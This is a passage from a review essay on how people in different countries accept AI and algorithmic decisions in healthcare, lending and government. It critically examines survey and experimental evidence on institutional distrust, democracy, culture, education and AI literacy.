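Only 16 of the 61 studies came from developing countries, and nine of those were from China. Research on public attitudes in general has the same bias. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) found that 28% of 251 studies covered the United States and under 6% covered India. Surveys from countries such as Jordan and Saudi Arabia are therefore useful even when small.

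For *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare* (Al-Dabbas, Khandakji and colleagues, 2026), research staff questioned 500 patients at seven Jordanian hospitals between July and October 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, patients agreed most strongly that AI should work alongside the doctor and not alone (4.47 on average). They agreed much less strongly that they would accept an AI's diagnosis if it proved more accurate than doctors (3.41). Answers to that question were unusually spread out, so many patients would accept and many would refuse, despite the middling average. A recommendation from their own doctor seemed to reassure them more, with an average of 3.85 for feeling comfortable relying on AI in that case.

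Al-Dabbas and colleagues found that Jordanian patients without a high-school education scored about half a point lower than graduates on readiness to use AI. Patients with less confidence in their digital skills also scored lower, while age and gender made no significant difference after adjustment. Education, digital confidence and the other background factors together explained only 10% of the variation in readiness. But the researchers measured readiness partly by asking whether patients wanted the AI and the doctor to review their case jointly. Someone who would never accept a diagnosis from an AI alone could agree with that, so a high score does not mean a patient would defer to AI.

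Saudi Arabia scored high on acceptance of AI in the University of Melbourne's survey of 47 countries, but Saudi patients waiting for their own scans were lukewarm. *Patients’ Attitudes Toward the Use of Artificial Intelligence as a Diagnostic Tool* (Baghdadi, Mobeirek and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 382 outpatients at a Riyadh hospital in August and September 2022. They were close to neutral on whether to trust AI with a radiologist's work. They slightly preferred a doctor even if computers were better at reading scans, and felt strongly that they should be able to discuss the results with a person. More than three-quarters had been to college, so a lack of education probably doesn't explain their caution. The two surveys were over two years apart, which may account for some of the contrast.

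### Health workers where doctors are scarce

In places with few doctors, the person who accepts or rejects an AI diagnosis is often a health worker with little medical training. *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues) reports that such workers in India, known as ASHAs, often think AI is infallible. According to Vota (2025), who writes about technology in development, the workers watched a video of an app diagnosing pneumonia, and many concluded that the app worked like a human brain.

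A worker who thinks the app reasons like a doctor will expect it to make mistakes mostly in difficult cases, as a doctor would. But diagnostic software can also fail on an easy case, for instance because the recording is poor or the patient differs from those in its training data. The worker would be least likely to suspect a mistake in these easy cases.

The health worker's patients may have even less basis for judging the app. They get its answers only through her, so their confidence in it may depend on their confidence in her. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, therefore consider patients' trust in health workers as well as in the AI. If the app is wrong and she passes its answer on, she may lose trust she needs for vaccinations and births.

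Newer tools answer health workers' questions instead of making diagnoses. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025) found in *ASHABot* that a WhatsApp chatbot backed by human experts gave Indian health workers a private way to get information. A worker who is embarrassed to show her supervisor what she doesn't know may therefore prefer the chatbot even if she thinks the supervisor is more reliable.

### Asking a chatbot for a diagnosis

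People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot have no doctor to make the final decision, an arrangement that only 4.4% of hospital patients preferred. But people who use chatbots are often choosing between a chatbot now and a doctor in several weeks, or between a chatbot and nothing.

*A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Lukas, 2024) surveyed 444 members of the German public and 351 mental health specialists. Some members of the public were already using chatbots to cope with emotional distress, but people were more open to using them in combination with a specialist. Patients in Germany often wait months for mental healthcare, so they may have only the chatbot while they wait. The study is a master's thesis based on online surveys, so it is better evidence that some people use chatbots to cope with distress than of how many do.

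People think less of advice when they know it comes from an AI, as the experiment with identical advice showed. When they don't know, they may prefer it. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, describes research in which participants could not tell a doctor's answers from an AI's and preferred the AI's. They had some sense of quality, since they rated accurate AI answers highest, but they rated inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctor's. Chatbot users know they are dealing with an AI and may be sceptical at first, but they have little chance of telling from an answer whether their scepticism was justified.

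## Do people accept algorithms because human institutions have failed them?

For many people the alternative to an algorithm is a corrupt official, a bank that turns them away or a doctor too far away to see. A scoring formula can't take bribes or favour relatives, so someone with these alternatives may prefer it even knowing that it makes mistakes. If this explains why acceptance is higher in India and Nigeria than in Finland, the difference comes from the quality of each country's officials and doctors, not from how gullible its people are.

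Johnson and Zhang, in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, note that scholars explain the spread of predictive algorithms partly by a preference for impersonal criteria over fallible human judgement. The appeal of impersonal rules is an old theme in sociology, and Weber wrote of rules applied "without regard for persons". Other scholars warn that the impersonal appearance of algorithms can make discrimination look justified.

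### Distrust and scarcity

This explanation combines two different reasons for accepting an algorithm, distrust and scarcity. A woman may accept a machine's decision because she expects the loan officer to cheat her, or because she has no loan officer to see, whether or not she would trust one.

Surveys of acceptance can't show whether people accept algorithms because they distrust human deciders or because they have no access to them, but the two explanations make different predictions. If the reason is distrust, people will choose the machine even when a human is available on the same terms, and they will object to a human reviewing its decisions. Acceptance should also rise when people learn something bad about the human deciders, and it should be highest among the groups whom officials treat worst. If the reason is scarcity, people will take the machine while they have nothing else, but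 they will welcome a human reviewer and go back to the doctor as soon as a clinic opens.

Scarcity is the harder of the two explanations to test, because nearly every experiment gives participants a human to choose. The limited medical evidence doesn't favour it. Tuberculosis practitioners were less willing to try AI in Jharkhand, where radiologists are few, than in Gujarat. Hospital patients in Africa chose diagnosis by AI alone hardly more often than Europeans did, though these patients had already reached a hospital. Some Indians borrowed from loan apps because they lacked the documents banks wanted. They fit the scarcity explanation much better, although they mostly showed reliance.

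### Reminding people of inequality

In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) report four experiments that tested something close to distrust. Participants imagined having severe shortness of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could go to either of two nearby hospitals, both short of supplies. In one, a doctor decided which patients got priority, and in the other, an algorithm did. Half the participants had first read facts about how unequally the disease affected people, by race in the United States and by class in Singapore.

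In the first three studies, participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor's hospital) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's). In the fourth, they chose between the two hospitals.

| Participants | Without the facts | With the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Black Americans | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| Study 1, White Americans | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Study 2, students in Singapore | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| Study 3, Black Americans | 2.05 | 2.60 |
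| Study 3, White Americans | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| Study 4, Black, Latino and Indigenous Americans | 21.0% chose the algorithm | 32.8% |
| Study 4, White Americans | 16.7% chose the algorithm | 20.4% |

Because the researchers assigned the facts at random, the facts must have caused the shift. In the first study, the shift was clearly larger among Black participants, who had more to fear from a biased doctor. In Singapore, students moved towards the algorithm only if they placed themselves low on the social ladder. These results are what we would expect if distrust makes people more willing to accept algorithms. Still, most people preferred the doctor. Only Black participants in the first study ended up on the algorithm's side of the midpoint, and they were barely past it. In the fourth study, 74% of those who had read about the inequality chose the doctor.

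The third and fourth studies are also less robust than the first two. Bigman and colleagues excluded participants who misremembered whether the text had mentioned inequality, or who failed other checks. With everyone included, the overall effect in the third and fourth studies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.086 and 0.073). The first two studies gave the same result with or without the exclusions, even though those in Singapore had removed 246 of 662 students.

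It is less clear that distrust of doctors caused the shift. In the third study, reading the facts lowered Black participants' respect for doctors' authority, but this accounted for only 0.06 of their 0.55-point move towards the algorithm. Trust in doctors, measured on a separate scale, did not account for a significant part of the move. The Singapore text described migrant workers who caught the virus in rooms where 12 to 20 people slept. It did not concern doctors, and a fairer triage system could not have prevented those infections. Perhaps participants were thinking about unfairness and picked whichever hospital sounded more impartial.

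Among participants who had read nothing about inequality, Black and White people rated the algorithm almost identically (2.02 and 2.06), which also weakens the explanation. Most of the Black participants presumably already knew that American medicine treats Black patients worse. If long-standing distrust of doctors were enough to move people towards machines, the two groups' ratings should have differed. It seems to take a fresh reminder, which a general survey about AI does not provide. People who have to bribe a clerk every month may be reminded often enough, but nobody in these studies was in that position.

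Two other findings are consistent with the main result. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments in which attributing inequality to external causes made people favour algorithmic decisions in healthcare and recruitment. The experiments had 961 participants in total, fewer than 140 each on average. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025), a study of government chatbots in China, cites Castelo's 2024 finding that people who perceive more corruption in government may prefer AI services because these spare them a bad experience with an official.

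### When distrust spreads to the machine

Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, asked Black and White Americans how much they mistrusted the healthcare system's treatment of their ethnic group, including whether they thought doctors had the group's best interests in mind. A week later, the same people read about a skin cancer screening in which either a doctor or an AI examined their photographs. Lee and Rich split the final sample of 187 people at the median into low-mistrust and high-mistrust halves.

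| Trust in the decision (out of 7) | Doctor | AI | Doctor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with low medical mistrust | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| People with high medical mistrust | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 (not significant) |

In this study, the high-mistrust group trusted the doctor 0.77 points less than the low-mistrust group did, and the AI 0.32 points less. Some of the mistrust may have spread to the AI, but trust in the doctor fell further. This narrowed the doctor's lead without putting the AI ahead. People often cite the study as showing that patients who mistrust doctors also mistrust medical AI, which is roughly half right.

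The data support even this reading only weakly. Lee and Rich conclude that the high-mistrust group found the doctor and the AI equally trustworthy, but with fewer than 100 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a real lead for the doctor. The published standard errors imply that the doctor's two leads, 0.80 and 0.35, could differ by this much by chance. The drop in trust in the AI could also be due to chance. Only the drop in trust in the doctor is clearly real, and that is to be expected from people who had just said they mistrusted doctors.

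Their interviews with 21 people, most of them with medium or high mistrust, are more helpful because they suggest why distrust of doctors draws some people towards AI and not others. Six interviewees thought that an AI could not be unfair. Three of these, two Black and one White, argued that doctors are biased against Black people and that an AI might avoid this bias. Another six, all Black and all with medium or high mistrust, feared that the AI would be biased too. One wanted to know who the developers had tested it on, since sensors have often had trouble with dark skin. People in both groups could hold the same low opinion of doctors but disagree about whether an AI would reproduce the medical system's bias.

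The same pattern appears in workplaces. Li and Bitterly (2022), in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management*, found that people trusted human managers more than algorithmic ones in supportive workplaces, but distrusted both equally in abusive ones. Abuse removed the human manager's advantage without giving the algorithm one, perhaps because the algorithm still belongs to the abusive employer.

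If people accept algorithms because they seem independent of distrusted institutions, distrust should carry over most readily to algorithms that an institution runs itself, such as government AI. In *Trusting Humans or Bots?*, 318 Chinese citizens saw more risk in a government chatbot than in a human official and were less inclined to use it. High trust in the government reduced this reluctance. The paper attributes the results to Chinese citizens seeing such chatbots as an extension of the state, so those who distrust the state have no reason to trust its chatbot more than its officials.

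A much larger survey had similar results. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers the organisation's member states, most of them rich democracies, and measures people's confidence that government agencies will achieve six things with AI, including lower costs and fair treatment. On average, 35% were not confident that agencies would achieve any of them. The figure was 40% among people who feel they may face discrimination, although according to the distrust account they should be especially likely to welcome an impartial machine. People who trust their government were more hopeful about its AI than those who don't.

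People who distrust those in charge therefore seem more willing to turn to a machine that looks independent of them, but seem to distrust a machine that those in charge own, trained or can switch off. A patient who thinks her doctor is prejudiced may turn to an app from a company she has never heard of, but she has less reason to turn to the hospital's own system. This account fits the results, but none of these studies changed only the machine's owner. The closest to a test is the experiment with Indian students, who preferred AI from a public body to AI from a private company, and that result does not suggest distrust of the state.

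### Democracy and acceptance in 47 countries

The best-known country-level evidence comes from Kiss and Rosa-García's *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (2025), which compares national averages from the University of Melbourne's survey of 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 democracy index. On average, people in less democratic countries accept AI more. The index alone accounts for 48.5% of the variation in acceptance between countries.

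Kiss and Rosa-García fitted a straight line to the data and then added other national characteristics, to see how much of the slope remained.

| What the analysis takes into account besides democracy | Change in acceptance (out of 5) for each extra point of democracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.133 |
| Gender, age, education and income per head | −0.066 |
| Knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and training in it | −0.034 |
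| All of these | −0.046 |

Without any adjustment, predicted acceptance is 0.67 points higher in a country that scores five points lower on the democracy index. With all the adjustments, the difference is 0.23 points, which is still statistically significant. The corresponding result for trust in AI is not significant.

Democracy also accounts for part of the gap between emerging and advanced economies. The gap in acceptance is 0.514 points, and including the democracy index in the analysis reduces it by 35%, to 0.335. Kiss and Rosa-García give a range of 35–40% across their measures of acceptance, trustworthiness and trust, though their coefficients imply as much as 45% for trust. The 35% reduction in the acceptance gap falls to 29% if Hungary, Poland and Romania are classified as advanced economies. With all the other characteristics included, the gap in acceptance shrinks to 0.070 and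 is no longer distinguishable from zero.

These figures cannot show that weak institutions cause acceptance. Less democratic countries in the survey also tend to be poorer and younger, and 47 data points are few for separating these influences. The full version of the analysis uses 11 characteristics, about one for every four countries. Kiss and Rosa-García say that their results are correlations and that adding more controls would risk fitting noise. To check whether AI had damaged democracy, rather than weak democracy increasing acceptance of AI, they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and got much the same result. This makes it less likely that AI's effect on democracy explains the correlation, but a third factor already present in 2017 still could.

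Controlling for people's confidence in using AI may also distort the result. If people with bad public services turn to AI sooner and so become confident in using it, the adjustment removes part of the effect under study. The adjustment is appropriate if enthusiasm for AI has some other source and makes people overrate their own skill. The slope of −0.046 could therefore be too small or too large.

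A democracy index covers elections, civil liberties, political participation and culture, and how well government functions, but it does not measure bribes or waiting lists. The United Arab Emirates scores low on democracy, but it has well-equipped hospitals and few of its residents have to bribe a clerk. Its people are still among the keenest on AI in the survey, which we would not expect if people accepted algorithms because institutions had failed them.

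Kiss and Rosa-García lean towards two other explanations. The first is habituation: people who have lived for years with authorities that never give reasons may stop expecting them, so a formula that gives none seems normal. The second is that people tend to defend the system they live under and extend the same tolerance to AI. Both explanations attribute acceptance of AI to acceptance of authority, whereas the distrust account attributes it to rejection of authority, but the national averages would look identical in either case.

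Individual answers can help to tell these explanations apart. If distrust leads people to accept AI, then within a country the people who think worst of officials should like AI best. In a study by Pham and colleagues of about 4,000 people in eight European countries, summarised by Kiss and Rosa-García, people in the less complete democracies had a more positive attitude to AI, as expected, but they also trusted their government more. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they liked AI because their government had failed them. The OECD also found that individuals who trust their government more tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI. National averages can be misleading because they don't show this link, and high-trust countries are not reliably more hopeful about government AI than low-trust ones.

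Bronwyn Howell's *WEIRD?* (2025), which analyses a 2023 survey in 31 countries, likewise finds that views of AI are less positive in richer, better educated and more democratic places. One explanation she considers is that people prefer precise algorithms to corrupt decisions. Another is that people in rich democracies rely on regulators to tell them what is safe, so a new law on AI may lead them to think AI is dangerous, whether or not the law is necessary. If so, some of the wariness in Europe comes from people's reliance on institutions that work. Culture may also matter, but that is a separate explanation.

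### Are the machines fairer?

People who expect a machine to treat them more fairly may be right, whatever their reasons. The strongest evidence comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, a US government program that supported small firms with more than $800 billion in loans during the pandemic. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) compares lenders in the program that processed applications by software with lenders that relied on staff. The government guaranteed every loan in full and fixed its size as a share of the firm's payroll, so lenders had no reason to worry about default. But they received far more applications than they could handle and had to decide which firms to serve.

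Online lenders with highly automated systems made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned firms. The share was 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks, which were the least automated. Much of the difference comes from wider access to credit and would exist even if every loan officer in America were fair. Software makes small loans profitable, Black-owned firms tend to need small loans, and online lenders can serve a neighbourhood without having a branch there.

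Howell and colleagues tested whether the officers were fair by using about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to different lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were as likely as similar firms to get the loan at automated lenders, but 12.3% less likely at conventional ones. Some of those refused by a bank found the money elsewhere, but Black-owned firms whose applications went to a conventional lender were still more likely to end up with no loan from the programme.

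The researchers also followed some smaller banks that switched to automated processing partway through. Before the switch, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after allowing for loan size and the firm's type and location. The effect was larger in places with more racial prejudice, based on measures including racist web searches and tests of bias. That pattern is difficult to explain without some discrimination by staff. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, a company that digitises documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, but the near-random applications came from a different firm.

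So Black business owners who expected better treatment from software than from a small bank were right. However, this software checked payrolls and paperwork. It did not predict who would repay, as a credit score does, and most of the worry about biased algorithms concerns such predictions. In slides for an earlier version of the paper, *Automation Can Mitigate Racial Disparities in Small Business Lending* (2021), Howell and colleagues listed the possibility that complex algorithms would increase statistical discrimination, meaning the use of race as a stand-in for risks the lender can't observe. An algorithm can do this through proxy data, without any record of an applicant's race. The loan programme provides no evidence on whether this happens, because it had no credit risk to predict.

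Some algorithms have also been unfair. Bigman and colleagues think algorithms are generally less biased than people and easier to correct, but they mention one that American hospitals used to select patients for special care and that systematically overlooked Black patients. The OECD describes how the Dutch government, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused 26,000 families of benefit fraud. The algorithm disproportionately singled out families with dual nationality or a migrant background, and it did harm that would have taken one prejudiced clerk many years.

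Bigman and colleagues' point about correction still has some merit. An auditor can run the same loan application through a program a thousand times, changing only the name, which is impossible with a loan officer. But applicants can't run this test themselves, and in countries with weak regulators they have less reason to assume that anyone else has. Those are also the countries where, under the institutional explanation, people would trust machines most.

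### When deferring is reasonable

When human institutions have a bad record, people have good reason to want a different decision-maker. But a bank's bad record is not evidence about how well a lending app decides. An applicant who correctly believes that loan officers are prejudiced, and concludes from this that the app is right, has granted the app what Kapania and colleagues call AI authority.

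She can reasonably choose the app over loan officers and still doubt its decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people like her apply for a loan and 80 of them would repay it. Loan officers approve 40 of those 80, while the app approves 52 of them, along with 5 of the 20 who would default. She should choose the app, because it gives a reliable borrower a 65% chance of approval instead of 50%. But the app refuses 43 people, and 28 of them, nearly two-thirds, would have repaid. If it turns her down, she has good reason to appeal or apply elsewhere, and should not conclude that she is a bad risk.

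In medicine, the alternative to an algorithm is often no clinician at all. Deferring to the algorithm is then reasonable if people who follow its advice do better than they would on their own. A system can fail to meet even this low standard. For example, a mother who would have taken her feverish child to a distant hospital may stay at home because an app wrongly reports no sign of pneumonia, in which case she would have been better off without its advice. It would be more sensible to act on the app's warnings but be wary of its reassurance, at least until someone has tested it on children like hers.

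She will rarely know whether anyone has. Without such evidence, trying the machine is a risk, and how reasonable that risk is depends on what she can lose and whether she can undo it. A first loan of 500 shillings from a licensed lender is a low-risk way to find out whether an app treats her better than the bank did, but there is no comparably safe way to find out whether an app is right about chest pain.

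## Do culture, education and knowledge of AI explain the differences?

Distrust of human institutions explains only part of why some people accept AI more readily than others. Culture and knowledge of AI are the other usual explanations. People in individualist countries accept AI less on average, though individualism may not be the reason. The effect of knowledge depends on how researchers measure it. People who score well on tests about AI tend to accept it less, while people who say they know a lot about it accept it more.

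### Individualism

People in individualist societies learn to value independence and self-expression, so they may worry more about uniqueness neglect, which makes some patients resist medical AI. In collectivist societies, where loyalty to family and group counts for more, people should mind less if a formula treats them like everybody else. Esade business school's research summary, *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, suggests that cultural values could matter more than economic factors.

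Kiss and Rosa-García tested whether individualism is related to acceptance and trust across countries, using an index based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The index covers 42 of their 47 countries. The table shows how many standard deviations acceptance and trust change when individualism rises by one standard deviation. Every row is adjusted for democracy.

| What else the analysis takes into account | Acceptance of AI | Trust in AI |
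|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.42 | −0.51 |
| Gender, age, education and income per head | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.46 |
| All of these, plus knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and training in it | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |

In the first row, individualism has a somewhat weaker effect than democracy on acceptance and a slightly stronger one on trust. By the last row, it has no detectable effect on either. Kiss and Rosa-García conclude that culture does little to change the link between democracy and acceptance, but this doesn't settle whether culture has an effect of its own.

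As with democracy, adjusting for people's confidence in using AI may hide a real effect in the last row. But even the first row doesn't support the uniqueness explanation, because the index measures values such as autonomy and loyalty, not how unusual people think they are. Testing this explanation properly would require asking people in several countries how exceptional they consider themselves and checking whether their answers account for the gap in acceptance.

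### Religion, history and exposure to robots

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, offer historical, religious and exposure-based explanations for why Asians might accept machines more readily than Westerners. The first two overlap. Early societies in both regions probably believed that spirits lived in animals, rivers and stones. Shinto and Buddhism kept some of this belief, so robots fit easily into the Japanese view of nature. Medieval Christianity ranked humans above everything except angels and God, and many Westerners still see humans as central, so a clever machine may look to them like an outsider and a rival.

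According to the exposure account, people like machines that they have encountered in friendly forms. Japanese comics feature Astro Boy, a robot who saves lives, while robots in Hollywood films tend to cause catastrophes. News reports about social robots are also less negative in China and Japan than in the United States. But the evidence on actual contact with robots is conflicting. One study found that Japanese people had encountered more robots than Americans had, and another that they had encountered fewer than Europeans.

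Yam and colleagues acknowledge that direct comparisons of East and West have produced conflicting results. Several of the findings they cite of favourable attitudes in Asia come from a single country, with no Western group for comparison. They also cite Bigman and colleagues' experiment with students in Singapore, but Americans in the same research reacted similarly.

These accounts fit the surveys of acceptance poorly. Japan is their main example, yet acceptance of AI is low there. People in Japan have little fear of AI doing human jobs, so a friendly image of robots may reduce fear without making people want an AI's decision. Liking robots with faces may have little to do with accepting an automated credit score. Animism also cannot explain the high acceptance scores in Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where most people are Muslim or Christian.

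### An experiment with Indian participants

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared 302 Indians with 351 people from OECD countries, mostly Europeans. Participants ran simulated drone missions in which they tried to save as many lives as possible or to stop a terrorist attack with as few deaths as possible. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options. They worked with a human expert in one part of the game and an AI expert in the other. The expert either advised them or made a decision that they could overrule. Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted each expert. The averages below are derived from the published regression results.

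| | Indian participants | OECD participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's ability | 5.22 | 5.66 |
| Trust in the human's ability | 5.46 | 5.14 |
| Overall trust in the AI | 5.11 | 5.32 |
| Overall trust in the human | 5.55 | 5.09 |

Indians trusted the human more than the AI, the opposite of what the surveys would suggest. But the difference between the two groups accounted for only about 2% of the variation in overall trust, and both groups followed the AI and the human equally often, a little over half the time. The options involved a trade-off between saving more people and being surer of saving anyone, so none was clearly right, and the results cannot show whether anyone relied too much or too little on the advice.

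The groups differed most over responsibility. On a scale from 1 to 7, Indians rated the AI's responsibility for the outcome at about 4.5, and the others rated it at 2.6. Indians also held the AI's programmers and sellers more responsible than the others did. The two groups rated their own responsibility equally. These ratings fit poorly with the self-blame that Kapania and colleagues heard about in their interviews, because people who hold the maker responsible have a reason to complain.

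The Indian participants were on average ten years older than the others and came from a different online platform. Three-quarters were men, and 81% had studied mathematics. Adjusting for these characteristics did not remove the differences in trust, but such a group can't represent India's population. The experiment is better evidence that national differences in trust can reverse from one task to another.

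### What people in four countries want from AI

For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China. Each imagined receiving an AI-assisted diagnosis, having an AI assess a loan application, or taking a course taught by AI. They then chose 11 times between two AI systems, each described by four of 11 ethical principles. Participants could not refuse AI altogether, so the experiment measured what people want from AI but not whether they accept it.

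People who imagined applying for a loan cared most about fairness, while those who imagined a diagnosis cared most about avoiding harm. Chinese participants gave much less weight than average to privacy and to avoiding harm. This could help explain the high acceptance of automated judgements in China, if people there have fewer objections to them.

However, Carroll and colleagues predicted choices better by sorting participants into four classes, based only on their choices, than by using their country and the setting. The largest class, with 47% of participants, cared a little about who was responsible for the system and had no other clear preference. The results imply that about 64% of the Chinese participants and 35% of the Australians belonged to it. Carroll and colleagues call this class "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members leave ethics to regulators. People who clicked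 at random would also fall into this class, and the Chinese participants came from a different online panel, which may have included more such people. Random clicking would shrink the weight on every principle, and nearly all the Chinese weights were below average. But it would not easily explain why the Chinese participants put fairness and transparency ahead of privacy.

### Does knowing less make people keener on AI?

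In four polls reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), between 64% and 74% of respondents expected people who know more about AI to want it more. All 36 executives questioned at a European insurance company would have marketed AI products to the more knowledgeable customers.

In five studies of individuals, Tully and colleagues found the opposite, that people with lower scores on AI literacy tests were more receptive to AI. The tests had 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. The last column of the table, calculated from the published statistics, shows how much of the variation in receptivity the test scores account for.

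| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 234 American students | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | 5% |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 8% |
| 1,006 Americans, representative of the population | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with general statements about AI | 0.5% |
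| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | 4% |

The result was weakest for the general statements, which came from an Ipsos opinion questionnaire. Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain much of how people answer Ipsos surveys.

Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. For example, if an AI predicts how funny people will find a joke, someone who knows little about AI may assume that this takes a sense of humour, and be awed that a machine has one. Someone who knows that the AI is matching patterns in earlier jokes and ratings is not awed, and is less drawn to it. In the representative sample, people with lower scores agreed more that AI "seems like wizardry" and with similar statements, but these beliefs accounted for only about 10–30% of the link between low scores and receptivity.

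In the study with general statements, people with lower scores also thought AI less capable and feared it more, but still wanted it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a teaching summary, warns that marketing AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it. The worry is sensible, though these participants tended to have a lower opinion of its abilities.

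A further study of 1,006 people supports the explanation better. Half rated tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and half rated similar tasks that do not, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more receptive to AI for the first kind of task but less receptive for the second. Most applicants probably see a credit score as a calculation, in which case those who know more about AI would accept it more readily. Among applicants who think the lender is judging their character, those who know less might be more accepting.

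Careless answering could produce much the same results. People who click through a survey without reading do badly on the test, and their other answers move towards the middle of the scale. They will therefore look keener on AI than they are in tasks where attentive people mostly prefer a human, and less keen where attentive people prefer the AI. This could produce the reversal between the two sets of tasks. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, but two of these were simple subtractions at the start of the survey, which won't catch everyone who stops reading later.

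The study of past use is open to the same doubt. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed that study's data separately for each kind of tool. Depending on the tool, between 65% and 78% of participants had not used image generators, AI productivity tools, website design services or health apps in the previous six months. Use of these tools was strongly linked to low AI literacy scores. The estimated chance of not having used one of them rose from 50% for people far below average in AI literacy to 82% for people far above it. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, and the link was statistically significant with some control variables but not with others.

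Inouzhe Valdes concludes that people who know less about AI try more kinds of AI products, which is a narrower claim than saying they are more receptive to AI in general. Careless answers would also produce this pattern, because someone who answers at random about a rarely used tool will nearly always be counted as having used it.

### Tested and self-reported knowledge

When surveys ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI, as the one of hospital patients in 43 countries did, those who report knowing more accept AI more. The same seems to be true across countries. In Kiss and Rosa-García's analysis, democracy accounts for 49% of the variation in acceptance. Adding how much people in each country report knowing about AI, how confident they are in using it and how many have had training raises this to 88%.

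The conflict with the test results could arise because test scores and self-ratings measure different things, or because one comparison is between people and the other between countries. A pattern among countries need not hold among the people in them. Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries, using an index of AI talent and a 2021 Ipsos survey. Receptivity was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice as much AI talent, or about 4 points after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. The index doesn't depend on self-ratings, but it counts things like AI job titles and programming activity, so it reflects the knowledge of a country's experts more than that of the survey's respondents.

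| Measure of knowledge | Comparing people | Comparing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores or an index of skills | More knowledge, usually less acceptance | More knowledge, less acceptance |
| Self-ratings | More knowledge, more acceptance | More knowledge, more acceptance |

The results depend on the measure used, not on whether researchers compare people or countries. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) shows this more clearly because it used both measures on the same people. Its 1,921 participants, recruited through social media in 20 countries, had an average age of 26. They answered 14 questions testing their grasp of statistics and rated their familiarity with algorithms, data and AI. They then rated, from 0 to 5, how likely they were to trust and recommend an algorithm in 12 scenarios. Six had low stakes, such as recommending music. The high-stakes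 scenarios included advising a court, selecting job candidates and deciding which patients to treat first, but none involved a loan.

In the high-stakes scenarios, people who got every statistics question right would trust the algorithm about 0.6 points less than people who got none right, according to the researchers' model. In low-stakes scenarios they would trust it more, by about 0.6 points if the scenario briefly described the algorithm's method and 0.25 if not. In all scenarios, trust was 0.55 points higher for each extra point of self-rated familiarity, measured from 0 to 5. The published effect sizes (−0.53 for statistics and 0.48 for familiarity) are similar in size but not directly comparable, because the first compares people with no right answers to people with all of them, while the second covers one step out of five.

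Some of the link between familiarity and trust may come from how they were measured. Participants rated both on sliders, and anyone who habitually pushes a slider to the right will appear both knowledgeable and trusting. That habit doesn't affect scores on a statistics test. People who like AI may also use it more and come to feel that they understand it. Self-descriptions and test scores also gave opposite results in Tully and colleagues' study of past use, where participants who described themselves as readier to adopt new technology used more AI, while those with higher test scores used less.

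Self-ratings can therefore identify people who are enthusiastic about AI, but they do not reliably identify those who understand it. People with high test scores distinguished more sharply between uses of AI, which gives some support to the idea that knowledge makes people choosier. Knowledge of AI also has several parts. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) reports that people with a better understanding of AI ethics found AI uses slightly less acceptable, whereas practical skill with AI made no clear difference to how acceptable people found personal uses.

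### Education

Unlike knowledge of AI, education relates to acceptance differently within countries than between them. Within countries, graduates tend to accept AI more than other people do, although acceptance hardly varied with education among hospital patients. But in Tully and colleagues' comparison of 27 countries, each additional year of schooling was associated with receptivity about 4 percentage points lower, after adjusting for AI talent, income and life expectancy.

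The countries with the most schooling now accept AI least, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides schooling, so more schooling might well raise a country's acceptance. Part of the national pattern may also come from the use of online panels, which tend to over-represent graduates most in countries with little schooling.

### How much lies between countries?

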